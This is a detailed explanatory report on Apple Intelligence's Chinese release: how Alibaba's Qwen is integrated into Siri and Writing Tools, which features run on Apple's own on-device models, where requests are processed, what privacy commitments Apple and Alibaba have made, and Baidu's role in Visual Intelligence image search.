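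Qwen could be more important in China than ChatGPT is elsewhere, because Chinese users will get a less capable Siri. Siri AI can remember what a user discussed with it days earlier and continue from there, according to 爱范儿's test of the overseas version. A more capable assistant presumably needs an outside chatbot less. The Siri that Chinese users will get in December resembles the one for which Apple designed the ChatGPT link in 2024, so it will probably rely on Qwen for a larger share of difficult questions. No published figures show how often either version passes a question on.

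爱范儿's second tester concluded that the Chinese release was essentially the first version of Apple Intelligence that overseas users got in 2024. That is a fair description of the functions, but 爱范儿 had pointed out a few days earlier that both Apple's models and Qwen have improved greatly since 2024. The same functions can give much better answers with a newer model, provided that users receive the answers in full.

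### What beta testers found

Most of the available evidence on Qwen's answers comes from two tests by 爱范儿, both published within a day of the beta's release on 4 November. Together they describe four requests to Qwen: the Jiuzhaigou itinerary, the air fare, the message to the manager and the question about the menu. DoNews adds some details, but its article retells the overnight test.

The tester gave both a time and a judgement for only one of the four, the itinerary. Qwen's answer appeared seven or eight seconds after the tester agreed to send the question. The tester considered this reasonably quick but found the answer poor, because its suggestions for hotels and sights were so brief that it was at best a first outline. The tester got a far better result by asking in the Qwen app.

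That comparison is the most useful finding in either test because both answers come from Qwen, which suggests that the weakness lies in how the service works inside Siri, not in what Alibaba's models can do. Siri may request short answers to suit its small window, or Alibaba may use a faster, less capable model for Apple's requests. The tester did not investigate the cause, and one itinerary cannot show whether the gap is typical. For now, someone planning a holiday would probably do better to open the Qwen app.

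The overnight test demonstrates the other three requests but does not evaluate the responses. For instance, it shows that Siri displayed Qwen's answer about the air fare, but not whether the fare was correct. DoNews writes that the Chinese version did not hallucinate, or invent facts, during the test, but so few requests are weak evidence of reliability.

Some of the testers' complaints probably have nothing to do with Qwen. The second tester used the "friendly" style on a curt message about a late proposal and found the result stiff, but that style is part of Apple's rewriting function. The overnight tester's iPhone 16 Pro became noticeably hot during continuous use of the AI features. Qwen runs on servers, so Apple's on-device models are the more likely cause.

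The testers reported no refusals by Qwen in either test. The four requests concerned travel, work and food, where a refusal would have been surprising, so they don't show how Qwen responds to politically sensitive questions on an iPhone. The testers also did not compare Qwen with ChatGPT on the same questions.

Both tests used the first beta, and Alibaba may have changed its models since. The thin itinerary shows how the integration performed in its first day or two of testing, and Apple's public release could be better.

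## The features that run on Apple's own models

Most of the features that iOS 27.3 adds to Chinese iPhones work without Qwen. Users can translate a phone call or remove a stranger from a photo without signing in to Alibaba's service. The table lists these features as 极果 and 凤凰网 described them, based on Apple's 31 October announcement.

| Feature | What it does |
|---|---|
| Live Translation | Translates messages, phone calls, FaceTime calls and, through AirPods, conversations in person |
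| Writing Tools, apart from "Compose with Qwen" | Rewrites, proofreads or summarizes text |
| Clean Up | Removes distracting objects from a photo |
| Photo and video search | Finds a picture or clip from a description in ordinary language |
| Memory movies | Makes a short film from the user's photos and videos to match a description |
| Genmoji | Makes a new emoji from a description |
| Priority messages and mail summaries | Moves urgent emails, such as today's boarding pass, to the top of the inbox and condenses long ones |
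| Smart replies | Suggests quick answers in Mail and Messages |
| Notification summaries and priority notifications | Condenses notifications and puts the most urgent first on the lock screen |
| Reduce Interruptions | Lets through only the notifications that need immediate attention |
| Transcript summaries | Summarizes audio recorded in the Phone and Notes apps |

Live Translation comes with the most conditions. It covers only certain languages, and Apple lists only its own Messages, FaceTime and Phone apps for it, not WeChat. 爱范儿 reports that translation in Messages also works over SMS and RCS, a newer messaging standard, so an iPhone owner can use it with someone on an Android phone. Translating a conversation in person requires newer AirPods, such as the AirPods Pro 2 or AirPods 5, with the latest firmware.

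极果 expects people to use notification summaries, translation and Clean Up most often. The mail features will matter little to anyone who reads email in another company's app. 极果 also notes that each function on Apple's list saves the user a little trouble in one place, and that none has Siri complete a task across several apps.

### What Apple has stated about its models

Apple's claim to run these features on its own models consists of one sentence attributing Apple Intelligence to generative models built by Apple. According to 澎湃新闻, Apple then lists what users can do, including cleaning up photos, creating Genmoji and learning about their surroundings with Visual Intelligence. Apple says in a separate sentence that it adds Qwen to "some" of the experiences.

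Together, the two sentences imply that Apple's models do whatever Qwen does not. 极果 drew that conclusion, and Constantin wrote more simply that the features run on Apple's own models. This is probably right as a general description, but Apple doesn't claim in either sentence that its models run everything outside the Qwen integration, which would be literally false. Visual Intelligence is on Apple's list, but its "Ask" button calls Qwen and its "Search" button uses Baidu by default.

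Qwen's sign-in and permission request are another reason to believe Apple's account of its other features. Notification summaries need no Qwen account, and asking permission for every summary would make them useless, so they almost certainly do not go through the Qwen integration. This reasoning rules out only the service that Alibaba runs, and Apple could still have used Alibaba's technology to make a model that Apple itself controls.

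Genmoji is the feature least certain to run on Apple's own models, because it produces images and the phones' permits list Alibaba's image model, Tongyi Wanxiang. But Apple includes Genmoji among the functions of a system that runs on its own models, and "Compose with Qwen" is enough to explain why the permits list Tongyi Wanxiang.

### The model Apple trained for China

On 14 August 2026 Reuters, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Apple had trained a large language model for the Chinese market. According to 爱范儿's summary the next day, the sources said that Apple and Alibaba had developed the model together and that Alibaba had supported the training. Neither company responded to Reuters' request for comment. PhoneArena's *Apple has trained its own AI model for the Chinese market* adds that there were no further details of Alibaba's support.

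Reuters also did not establish where the model's initial weights came from or whether Apple based it on Qwen. This is the most important gap in the story, because "Apple trained its own model" could describe several quite different things:

- Apple may have started with random numbers and trained the whole model itself, with Alibaba supplying computing power or Chinese text.
- Apple may have taken the weights of a published Qwen model and trained them further. Apple could then run and modify the result as it liked, but much of what the model knew would come from Alibaba's training.
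- Apple may have had a larger model, perhaps Qwen, write examples and trained a smaller model to imitate them, a technique known as distillation. The phone would then contain none of the larger model's weights, although the smaller model would have learned from its answers.

爱范儿 says that "Apple's own model" need not mean one that Apple trained alone or from scratch, and suggests that Apple may have used distillation. It also lists work that Alibaba could have done, including preparing Chinese text, adding local knowledge, safety training and testing the finished model. This is informed guesswork, but Apple's work with Google makes it plausible. 爱范儿 says Apple decided the architecture, abilities and training process of its latest models, which carry Apple's name even though Google contributed model technology, computing power and some of the infrastructure.

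That precedent limits what anyone can conclude from Apple's October statement. If Apple counts models it developed with Google as its own, it could also describe a model based on Qwen's weights as "built by Apple". Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models, so starting from one would have been a convenient way to get good performance in Chinese, but no source reports that Apple did so.

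The break with Apple's earlier plan that Reuters described may be smaller than it sounds, because BGR had already written in 2025 that the on-device models in China would remain Apple's. The new information in the Reuters report was that Apple had trained a model specifically for China, with Alibaba's help.

This model is probably in the iOS 27.3 beta, but that has not been confirmed. On 31 October, 爱范儿 wrote that Chinese iPhones use Apple Foundation Models that Apple developed and customized for mainland users. That fits the Reuters report well, but 爱范儿 did not quote Apple on the customization.

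The China model is also unlikely to run every feature. Reuters described a language model, which can rewrite an email or summarize a message. Filling in the background after removing a passer-by from a photo, or drawing an emoji of a cat on a bicycle, normally takes an image-generating model. Apple may have trained separate image models for China or may be using the same ones as elsewhere.

Apple had models running on Chinese phones during the accidental release in March 2026, five months before the Reuters report. Owners who downloaded a model then may have received the China model or an early version of it, but they may equally have received the international models, because Apple Intelligence has supported Chinese since iOS 18.4, as BGR notes. The writing, photo and emoji functions that worked in March are all on Apple's October list, so Apple's plans for this part of the release seem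 to have changed little in between.

### Apple's 2026 model family

Apple has published much more about the models it uses outside China. The current generation, Apple Foundation Models 3 (AFM 3), has five models, according to 爱范儿's summary of Apple's technical material. Two are small enough to run on a phone.

AFM 3 Core is a dense model, meaning it uses all 3 billion of its parameters for every request. It handles tasks where the user expects an immediate response. AFM 3 Core Advanced is sparse, so it uses only 1 to 4 billion of its 20 billion parameters for a given request. Counterpoint Research gives the same total sizes.

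The sparse design gets around a shortage of working memory. A phone has plenty of flash storage, where it keeps apps and photos, but much less of the fast working memory from which its chip computes. If each parameter took up half a byte, a plausible figure for a compressed model, 20 billion parameters would fill 10 GB of working memory, which is more than a phone can spare. One to 4 billion would need only 0.5 to 2 GB. The model therefore works as follows:

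1. The phone keeps the whole model in flash storage.
2. When a request arrives, the model examines the complete instruction and selects the groups of parameters, called experts, that suit it.
3. The phone loads those experts into working memory. A set of shared experts, which handles general abilities, takes part in every request.
4. The model produces its answer with these experts and makes a new selection only if it has to.

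Many large models on servers also use experts, but they usually reselect them for every token. Servers have enough fast memory to do this, but a phone would have to keep fetching parameters from storage, which would slow the answer. Apple calls its alternative Instruction-Following Pruning. According to 爱范儿, summarizing a notification or rewriting a sentence can use few active parameters, while speech or a request involving several apps can use more.

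The extra storage that Apple Intelligence takes up on an iPhone 17 Pro or iPhone Air suggests that these phones have the larger model.

The other three models run on servers. AFM 3 Cloud takes ordinary requests that are too demanding for the phone. ADM 3 Cloud generates and edits images and makes Genmoji. AFM 3 Cloud Pro, the most capable of the five, handles complex reasoning and can use software tools to carry out a task.

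Apple first trains the models on a common foundation, then separately for different purposes, such as speech, images or use on a phone. Later stages include training on example answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards good responses) and preparing the parameters to be stored at lower precision to save space. Apple lists public, licensed, open-source and artificially generated material among its training data. It says it does not train these models on users' private data or their interactions with its products.

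Nobody has shown that the China model resembles any of these. Its size, architecture and test results are unpublished. 爱范儿 suggests that the sparse design might suit China because Apple could improve the model's Chinese without using much more memory or battery power.

Apple's model in China may not closely match AFM 3. AFM 3 models run the features that Apple announced in June 2026, and Apple has left those features out of the Chinese release. Google also helped develop AFM 3, which could complicate approval in China. And if the registration number for Apple Intelligence contains a date, that date is a year earlier than AFM 3, although Apple may have changed the model since then.

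However, Apple designs its models around its own chips, which are the same in China, so developing an entirely different architecture for one country would make little sense. The China model may well be an Apple design, of this generation or an earlier one, with different training. Even if it is, Apple's published results for AFM 3 would not indicate how well a Chinese iPhone summarizes an email, because training affects quality as much as architecture does.

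### Whether Qwen is the "backbone"

Xinhua quoted Wang Xiaojie, an AI expert, as calling Qwen the "primary system-level AI backbone". If that is right, Apple Intelligence in China should be largely useless without Qwen.

On 15 July, Quartz (2026), citing an Alibaba spokesperson's comments to CNBC, reported that Qwen would "power" Apple Intelligence on all of Apple's major platforms in China, which could suggest that Alibaba's model runs most of the system. But the spokesperson also described the integration as a way for users to draw on Qwen's features, and TechNode (2026) wrote the same day that Qwen would be "integrated into" Apple Intelligence. The latter two descriptions fit an optional chatbot at least as well as a foundation for the whole system.

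In August, Apple briefly published a guide for Mac users that explained how to call Qwen from Siri and Writing Tools. 朱, in *苹果终于把千问接进Siri*, concluded from it that Qwen was becoming one of the external models behind Apple Intelligence in China. In 朱's account, Apple's own on-device models handle much of the personal work, and the system calls an outside model for harder questions. The article also speculates that Apple might keep control of the hardware and software while choosing a different supplier of the underlying models in each market. The guide supports the conclusion that Qwen is becoming an optional external model, but not this broader speculation.

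By 31 October both companies were describing Qwen as an addition to Apple's system. Alibaba presented the integration as optional, and its chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke of Qwen joining Apple's ecosystem. Alibaba's description is strong evidence because the company had a clear commercial interest in claiming a larger role. Xinhua published the description in the same article as Wang's remark.

A user who leaves Qwen switched off loses "Compose with Qwen", the "Ask" button in Visual Intelligence and Siri's answers to harder questions. Every feature in the table above should still work.

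Wang's view can be defended in two ways. First, Qwen takes the most difficult requests and is probably the most capable model a Chinese iPhone can reach, so "primary" might refer to ability rather than the number of features. That is reasonable, but it is a different claim. Second, Apple's China model may itself derive from Qwen. If Apple did start with Qwen's weights, the phone would use Alibaba's technology whenever it rewrote a paragraph, even for someone who had never enabled the Qwen integration. "Backbone" would then fairly describe the language features, though probably not Clean Up or Genmoji. Xinhua does not report that Wang made this second argument, and there is so far no evidence that Apple's model derives from Qwen.

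Some accounts instead understate Apple's reliance on outside models. Users in China need another company's language model to generate text from scratch, but PhoneArena wrote in August that Apple would not rely on one for Apple Intelligence there.

Counterpoint Research made a more useful comparison with Google's Gemini in July. It expected Qwen to have a deeper and probably more visible role than Gemini has elsewhere. Qwen is more visible, as its name appears in Apple's menus. Whether its role is deeper is more doubtful, because Apple used Gemini's technology to build one of its own models, whereas Qwen's only confirmed role is to answer requests as an outside service.

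### What the first release leaves out

The largest omission is Siri AI. The rebuilt assistant can understand what is on the screen, search the user's photos, emails and messages, and act across several apps, according to 爱范儿. The Siri that Chinese users will get can call Qwen but has none of those abilities. Users might mistake it for Siri AI because it has the same glowing border around the screen.

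The other features of the new generation are also unavailable, for the regulatory reasons Apple has given. Apple (2026) already listed simplified Chinese as a supported language in June, so a lack of Chinese is not the main obstacle. Constantin reported that Siri AI gained five more languages in late October but remained unavailable in mainland China.

Bloomberg had predicted most of this two weeks before the announcement. *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* reports that Bloomberg expected the release to lack Siri AI, Image Playground and the newer version of Genmoji, and to offer only limited tools for generating text. Apple's announcement confirms that Siri AI is not included. Image Playground is also missing from the published feature lists, but the reports do not quote Apple as ruling it out by name.

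Apple's list includes Genmoji, and its description of the feature, in which the user types some words and gets an emoji, fits the original version. This is consistent with Bloomberg's reporting, since Bloomberg said only that the newer version would be missing. People in China and abroad will therefore probably have different versions under the same name.

The forecast about text needs more correction. Apple's own models have a limited role, but "Compose with Qwen" can write new text and make images, which partly makes up for the lack of Image Playground. The release will seem more limited to users who leave Qwen off, because they will have no tool from Apple for writing new text or making a picture larger than an emoji.

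On 15 October, Tim Cook told 澎湃新闻 that the first set of features would include Live Translation, Writing Tools and Clean Up, but not Siri AI, and that a test version would arrive later that month. Developers got the test version on 4 November, and its features matched his description.

Later additions could be slow to reach China. 爱范儿 asked in August whether Apple's models for China would gain new abilities at the same time as those abroad, and whether Apple would have to adapt and assess each addition to Siri AI separately for China. In China, Siri AI would probably also need a substitute for AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. Apple has not announced one.

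## Where each request is processed: the phone, Apple's servers or Alibaba's cloud

In the Chinese release, Apple's own features appear to run mostly on the phone, while requests to Qwen go to Alibaba. Apple has not said whether its own servers, which handle larger requests in other countries, process any requests from users in mainland China. Where a request is processed determines who could read or keep it, and neither company receives text that stays on the phone.

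### On the phone

爱范儿's report on the October announcement describes a two-layer system, with Apple's models on the phone and Qwen in the cloud. Several features, including Clean Up and Live Translation, run entirely on the phone. According to the report, Apple stressed that it does not store the personal data these features use and cannot access it. After trying the beta, 爱范儿 reported that basic text polishing also runs on the phone.

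The beta's behavior suggests that the phone does this work. The update took up 12 GB, and Live Translation needed a further download of about 2 GB for each language. Photo search, memory movies and notification summaries were not fully usable at first because the phone had to index the user's material, which the tester expected to take a day or two. Apple would have little reason to require the language downloads or the indexing if it ran these features remotely, though this doesn't rule out some help from a server.

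Clean Up's results were uneven, possibly because its model has to be small enough to run on a phone. It neatly removed distant, sharply outlined subjects from plain backgrounds, and the photo file shrank by only about 0.2 MB. In a picture with a large area of grass and cobblestones, it left a blurred patch that clashed with the sharp image around it. A larger model on a server might have done better, but the tester did not compare the two.

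In one version of its general privacy notice, Apple attributes summaries of emails, messages and notifications to on-device models, in addition to the priority ranking of notifications. Apple did not write these passages specifically about the Chinese release, but it has no obvious reason to use a server in China for features that already run on the phone abroad.

It is less certain where Genmoji are made, because the current international system uses a server model for them. But China appears to be getting the original 2024 version, which ran on the device.

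Supported iPhones may not all run the same model. 快科技's *iOS 27代码确认：国行AI功能要上线了！iPhone 15 Pro及以上都能用* (2026) reported in August that a more capable on-device model would work only on iPhones with 12 GB of memory and still needed review. Abroad, too, only newer hardware such as the iPhone 17 Pro can run the larger of Apple's two on-device models. However, 快科技 also expected the Chinese version to act across several apps, which the December release will not do, so its forecast about the larger model may also be wrong.

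#### The registration as evidence

The July registration, which was for an on-device service, is the best official evidence that Apple's part of the system runs on the phone. Counterpoint Research emphasized the registration's on-device limit and considers on-device AI important for data privacy in China.

To also answer requests with a large model on its own servers, Apple would presumably need a registration covering that service. None of the three registration numbers in the iPhones' network access permits is identified as belonging to an Apple server model.

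The registration does not prove that every Apple feature runs entirely on the phone, because it shows what kind of service Apple registered but not how each feature works. An iPhone can still contact a server, since it can call Qwen under Alibaba's registration. Apple could also have a separate registration that nobody has noticed, or the regulator could interpret "on-device" loosely enough to allow some server processing.

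Text in the fifth beta of iOS 27 suggests the same thing as the registration, but reports of it differ. TechNode's *iOS 27 Beta Code Points to China-Specific Apple Intelligence Setup* (2026) says the phone would process requests itself and would not send them to Apple or to the local company that supplies the safety component. 快科技 says the phone would prioritize local processing, which means some requests could still be processed elsewhere.

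TechNode's version is more specific because it includes an explicit denial that Apple receives requests. But both versions are short paraphrases, and Apple may have revised the text before iOS 27.3. The denial also cannot apply to the Qwen integration, which exists to send requests elsewhere. Even under TechNode's reading, Apple would still collect some information anonymously and share it in aggregate.

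### On Apple's servers

A server normally has to read a request to process it, so whoever runs the server could read it too. With Private Cloud Compute, Apple tries to prevent this through the system's design as well as its privacy policy.

A request goes through these steps:

1. The phone determines whether its own models can handle the request. If not, it selects the data that the task requires, rather than uploading everything it knows about the user.
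2. The phone checks that the server is running software that Apple has published for inspection. It refuses to communicate with a server that fails the check.
3. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can read it. The system also hides the user's IP address.
4. The server decrypts the request in an isolated part of its memory, runs the model and sends back an encrypted reply.
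5. The server deletes the request and the reply.

When Apple announced the system in June 2024, Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said that the servers had no permanent storage and could not keep logs, according to 环球网 (2024), a Chinese news site. Apple hides IP addresses with the same method it uses in iCloud Private Relay, a service that conceals people's web browsing.

This system differs from an ordinary promise of confidentiality mainly because Apple publishes the server software. Researchers can check it for a function that logs requests, and a phone should reject a server whose software has been secretly changed, even if Apple made the change and limited it to one group of servers. Users still have to trust the hardware, and researchers can miss a flaw.

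In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to computers in Google's cloud. 虎嗅网's *库克离场后苹果AI权力重组，WWDC26发布自研模型与隐私架构* (2026) describes a chain of protections that combines Google's Titan security chip with Intel and Nvidia technologies that keep data encrypted or isolated while a processor is working on it. These protections are meant to prevent any third party, including Google, from reading a request during processing. This is relevant to China because Apple does not have to own the building or the machines to offer Private Cloud Compute.

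### Whether Private Cloud Compute operates in mainland China

Apple has not said where each request is processed. In August, 爱范儿 noted that there was no public information about where Apple would host its cloud models for China, or whether it would use the full Private Cloud Compute design for them. Reports of the October announcement did not include this information either.

Apple's general documents do not settle the question either. Apple states that Apple Intelligence "may" send a request to Private Cloud Compute, but this describes the product as a whole and does not commit Apple to providing the servers in every country. Its security descriptions cover how the servers protect data, but not which users they serve. Apple's Chinese-language privacy policy directs readers to a separate notice for mainland China and to notices for individual features, but it is dated 30 July 2025, more than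 a year before the Chinese beta. The privacy notice that accompanies the finished version of iOS 27.3 should be a better guide.

The first release appears to make little or no use of Apple's servers, judging by its features. Apple has left out Siri AI and apparently also Image Playground and the newer Genmoji, all of which depend on servers in other countries. It has kept an older emoji generator that can run on a phone. 快科技 had reported in August that functions relying on overseas computing power would not be available.

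爱范儿's October description fits this pattern. In August, the outlet had guessed that Chinese iPhones would use the phone itself, a cloud controlled by Apple, and Qwen. Its account of the actual announcement mentions only the phone and Qwen. The outlet may have been simplifying for readers, but a working Apple cloud in China would have been a notable omission.

Writing Tools is the main reason for doubt. When a user outside China wants to proofread or edit an email, the phone may send the text to Private Cloud Compute, so even an apparently simple function can need a server. The Chinese version has the same function, and DoNews gives the example of summarizing an industry report several thousand characters long, which takes much more computation than softening one sentence. The phone may be able to do this alone, perhaps more slowly or with a worse result. It may also limit the length of the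 text in China, or use a server that Apple has not mentioned.

It is more likely than not that Private Cloud Compute plays no part in the December release. A tester could get better evidence by putting a Chinese iPhone in airplane mode and trying to proofread texts of increasing length. If long texts worked offline, the phone would not need a server for them. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the app might require a connection for another reason. iPhones abroad can produce a report of the requests they have sent to Private Cloud Compute, and the same report from a Chinese phone would be more direct evidence.

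If Apple later brings the system to China, the software it runs may matter more than who hosts it. Counterpoint Research expects that the data will have to stay with a local cloud company, but the arrangement with Google suggests that Apple could accept an outside host and keep its protections. An authority or hosting company that wanted to read requests would need different server software. Apple would then have to either publish that software, which would let researchers see the change, or stop offering Chinese users the same means of inspection.

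#### What the iCloud arrangement does and does not imply

Since 2018, Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, a state-owned company in Guizhou province, has operated iCloud for people whose Apple Accounts are registered in mainland China. Apple has therefore already let a Chinese company run an important service that stores users' photos, backups and documents. This precedent makes local hosting of an AI service easier to imagine.

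Apple Intelligence requests do not necessarily go to Guizhou just because iCloud data is stored there. iCloud has to keep photos for years, whereas Apple designed Private Cloud Compute to keep nothing after the reply. Storing files also mostly takes disks, while running a large model takes fast AI chips, so a data centre built for storage may not be able to run the model.

Who operates a user's iCloud depends on the region of their Apple Account, while anyone who bought their iPhone in mainland China gets the mainland version of Apple Intelligence. Someone with a mainland iPhone and a US account would therefore have the Chinese AI features, but their iCloud data would not be stored in Guizhou.

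The iCloud arrangement does affect where photos are stored after the AI has edited them. Suppose a user in Beijing with a mainland account removes a stranger from a photo. Clean Up edits the picture on the phone, which keeps the editing private, but if the user has turned on iCloud Photos, the phone then uploads the edited picture to the service that the Guizhou company operates.

### In Alibaba's cloud

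When a user consults Qwen, the phone sends the question and any document or photo the user has selected, according to Alibaba's statement in 凤凰网科技's *阿里巴巴：千问将进入iPhone的Siri和写作工具，用户数据不用于训练* (2026). Visual Intelligence shares what the camera sees, which can easily include more than the user is asking about. For example, a photo of a medicine bottle on a desk might also show a letter with a name and address.

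Neither company has published a list of the other data sent with a request. If Apple follows its practice with ChatGPT, Alibaba will receive a few details about the device and a rough location, but not the user's IP address. However, Apple has promised to hide the address only from OpenAI.

The bigger difference from ChatGPT is that Qwen requires users to sign in, so Alibaba can link their requests even if it never learns their IP address. Apple says that when someone uses ChatGPT without an account, OpenAI receives nothing tied to their Apple Account.

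How much Alibaba learns about the person depends on how they sign in. If they use an existing Qwen account, Alibaba can link a question asked through Siri to whatever it already knows about that account. This will often include a mobile number, which people in China have to register under their real name. Signing in through Apple with a hidden email address gives Alibaba less information at first. Alibaba would still see that the requests come from the same account, and it is unclear whether it also asks these users for a phone number.

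Requests to Qwen do not get the protections of Private Cloud Compute, but neither do requests to ChatGPT, because both chatbots are outside services. Lovejoy, in *Apple reveals how Siri AI features work in China*, saw the login requirement as a significant clue that Chinese users would not get those protections. That is right about requests to Qwen but slightly unfair as a comparison, and the login requirement does not show how Apple treats requests to its own models. Saleem (2026), in *Apple Intelligence Turns To Alibaba's Qwen In China*, had suggested a more useful comparison in July, expecting Qwen to work much like the ChatGPT link while Apple reserved its private servers for its own models.

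Apple may also receive some information. When people use ChatGPT through Apple's software, Apple records details such as the number of requests and their approximate size. If they ask through Siri, Apple also collects information about the request itself, which it does not tie to the Apple Account. Siri is the way of reaching Qwen most similar to this arrangement, so both Apple and Alibaba could have data about a question to Qwen. Apple has not published the corresponding terms for China.

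#### How long Alibaba keeps requests

Alibaba has not announced how long it keeps requests. It must keep at least some for a while, because people who sign in with a Qwen account can see their past requests in the Qwen app. It is not clear whether deleting a conversation there also removes it from Alibaba's servers, or whether Alibaba keeps a similar history for people who sign in through Apple.

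Chinese regulation limits the retention of user data but doesn't specify a number of days. Under Article 11 of the Interim Measures on generative AI, a provider must not collect unnecessary personal information or illegally retain requests and usage records that could identify a user. It must also respond to people who want to see, copy, correct or delete their personal information, which gives users grounds to ask Alibaba for deletion. But because the rule bans only illegal retention, a company may still keep records that another law requires or permits it to keep.

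Alibaba has not announced anything comparable to the ban on storing ChatGPT requests that people make without an account.

#### The pledge not to train

Alibaba's firmest commitment is that it will not train its models on requests or the generated replies. According to MacRumors, Apple's withdrawn guide for Mac users said Alibaba was barred from using submitted material to train *or improve* its models. "Barred" suggests that Apple imposed the condition in its agreement with Alibaba, which would make the pledge harder to abandon than a voluntary policy. "Improve" is broader than "train" and could also rule out, for example, having employees read failed answers to work out what went wrong.

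王智远, a commentator on the portal 凤凰网, argued in *苹果选择千问，阿里AI拿到大结果* (2026) that Alibaba meant this promise for regulators as much as for users. That is plausible, and it would give Alibaba another reason to keep the promise. But outsiders cannot easily check whether it does. Apple lets researchers examine the server software for Private Cloud Compute, and Alibaba has announced nothing similar for Qwen.

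The pledge not to train on users' questions also doesn't prevent a company from storing them, scanning them for prohibited content or giving them to the authorities when the law requires. The pledge may not apply in Alibaba's own app, either. When someone follows Siri's link to the Qwen app to continue a conversation, the app's ordinary terms probably apply, and they may differ.

### Whether Qwen itself runs on the iPhone

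Some reports give the impression that Alibaba's model is on the phone. 快科技 wrote in August that Qwen would be the underlying AI of the Chinese version and let Apple's devices understand text and recognize images. A network access permit that mentions Qwen does not establish that the phone stores the model, because a phone can offer a model that runs elsewhere.

The June 2025 release of Qwen3 for Apple's MLX framework seems more concrete, because it did make local use easier. GuruFocus' *Alibaba and Apple team up on local AI models for China* explains that Alibaba offered the models at four levels of precision, the number of bits used to store each parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB at 16 bits, the highest level, but about 4 GB at 4 bits. The 16-bit version would be too large for a phone's memory, but the 4-bit version could conceivably run on a recent iPhone.

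That does not show that Apple ships one. The release was useful to developers regardless, and it also covered powerful desktops such as the Mac Pro, according to iDrop News' *Apple to Launch Apple Intelligence in China amid US Concerns*. Apple would not have needed a public release to put Qwen into iOS, because Alibaba could have given it the model privately and Apple's engineers could have converted it.

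A Qwen model has reportedly been compressed from 54 GB to under 4 GB. If the original used the usual 16 bits per parameter, it had about 27 billion parameters, and the compressed version stores each in little more than one bit on average. A file of that size would fit within the 8 GB that Apple Intelligence can already occupy on most supported iPhones. A fairly large Qwen model could therefore fit on a phone, but this is not evidence that Apple has installed one. Anyone may compress a model whose weights are public, and a model that fits may still be too slow, too inaccurate or too demanding on the battery for Apple to use.

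Alibaba has models small enough to consider running on a phone. 王智远 notes that the Qwen family ranges from small on-device models to a flagship with 2.4 trillion parameters, and that Alibaba has released more than 460 models openly. At 4 bits per parameter, the flagship would need about 1.2 TB, more than most iPhones can store. A small Qwen model can therefore run on an iPhone in a developer's app even if the model that answers questions in Siri does not run on the phone.

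The way the integration works is strong evidence against the claim that Qwen runs on the phone. Alibaba says permission requests appear before questions, documents and images are sent to Qwen. If the model were on the phone, there would be nothing to send, and little reason for an Alibaba account or a history of requests in Alibaba's app. 爱范儿 also explicitly says that Qwen runs in the cloud.

Apple's own China model might derive from Qwen. Even then, Apple would control the model, and using it would not send the user's text to Alibaba.

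### Six everyday requests

In the table, "stated" means Apple or Alibaba has said where the request is processed in the Chinese release, and "reported" means the press has. "Inferred" means the location follows from other evidence, such as how the feature works abroad.

| Request | Where it is processed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a stranger from a holiday photo with Clean Up | The phone | Reported by 爱范儿 |
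| Translate a phone call | The phone | Reported by 爱范儿 |
| Put the most urgent notifications first | The phone | Inferred from Apple's general privacy notice |
| Make a Genmoji of a cat on a bicycle | Probably the phone | Inferred from the apparent use of the original version |
| Proofread a report of several thousand characters with Writing Tools | The phone or possibly Apple's servers | Unknown |
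| Ask Siri to plan a four-day trip and agree to use Qwen | Alibaba's cloud | Stated by Alibaba, which says the request is sent to Qwen |

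## What Baidu contributes

When someone in China points an iPhone at an object and taps "Search" in Visual Intelligence, the request goes by default to Baidu, which looks for similar pictures. This is the only part of the Chinese version where testers have seen Baidu's technology in use. The press has also reported that Baidu has a role in Siri, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

### Searching and answering

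An image search engine keeps an index of pictures from the web. It typically uses a model to turn each picture into a list of numbers that represents what the picture looks like. It converts the user's photo the same way, then returns the indexed pictures whose numbers are closest, usually with links to the pages they came from. The user has to work out the answer from these results, whereas Qwen takes the photo and a question and writes a reply.

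爱范儿 describes the technology behind "Search" as Baidu's visual model, so both Alibaba and Baidu use AI. However, Baidu's model matches pictures and does not write an answer. Press reports give Baidu a similar role in Siri, where it finds information for the assistant.

Suppose a user in Hangzhou sees a flowering shrub and wonders whether it would be safe in a flat with a cat. The published tests don't include a plant, so the steps below are based on the testers' results with other objects.

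With "Ask", which calls Qwen:

1. The user holds down the camera button, points the phone at the shrub and taps "Ask".
2. They enter a question, such as "What is this, and is it poisonous to cats?"
3. The photo and the question go to Alibaba, if the user has signed in.
4. Qwen replies in text, perhaps that the shrub is an oleander and that cats must not eat it.

With "Search", which uses Baidu:

1. The user opens the camera view in the same way and taps "Search".
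2. The photo goes to Baidu without a question.
3. Baidu returns similar pictures.
4. The user compares them with the shrub, finds its name and then looks up separately whether it is poisonous to cats.

"Ask" is quicker and addresses the risk to the cat. But if Qwen mistakes the shrub for a harmless one, the user may get a fluent but wrong answer with nothing to check it against. "Search" lets the user compare the leaves with several pictures, although a similar-looking species could still mislead them. "Search" is the more obvious choice for someone who wants to buy a lamp they saw in a café, because they need a product page rather than an explanation.

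The photo almost certainly leaves the phone on both routes, since an index of the web's pictures would not fit on an iPhone. Alibaba's promise not to train its models on users' requests applies to Qwen, not Baidu. The testers do not mention a sign-in or permission request for "Search", but they may have left those steps out.

### Why Apple needed a Chinese search company

The version of Apple Intelligence that Apple mistakenly switched on in China in March 2026 used Google's image search. iphonewalle's *Apple Intelligence Accidentally Goes Live in China Before Regulatory Approval*, which relays Mark Gurman's reporting for Bloomberg, notes that China bans Google. Ordinary users there could not have relied on the feature.

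A model on the phone may recognize that a photo shows a running shoe, but finding the same shoe on sale takes a current index of web pages, which Apple could not have supplied just by training another model. A Chinese search company has such an index and can offer it legally in China.

The Google detail also qualifies Gurman's statement that the service had been ready for months. The writing and photo functions may well have been ready, but the image search in the March version was unsuitable for China. Apple either still had to replace it or had not yet switched on the replacement.

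### How strong the evidence is

The best evidence for Baidu's role comes from tests of the iOS 27.3 beta. 爱范儿's second tester found that "Search" used Baidu by default, and DoNews reports the same from the overnight test. Apple could still change the default before the public release.

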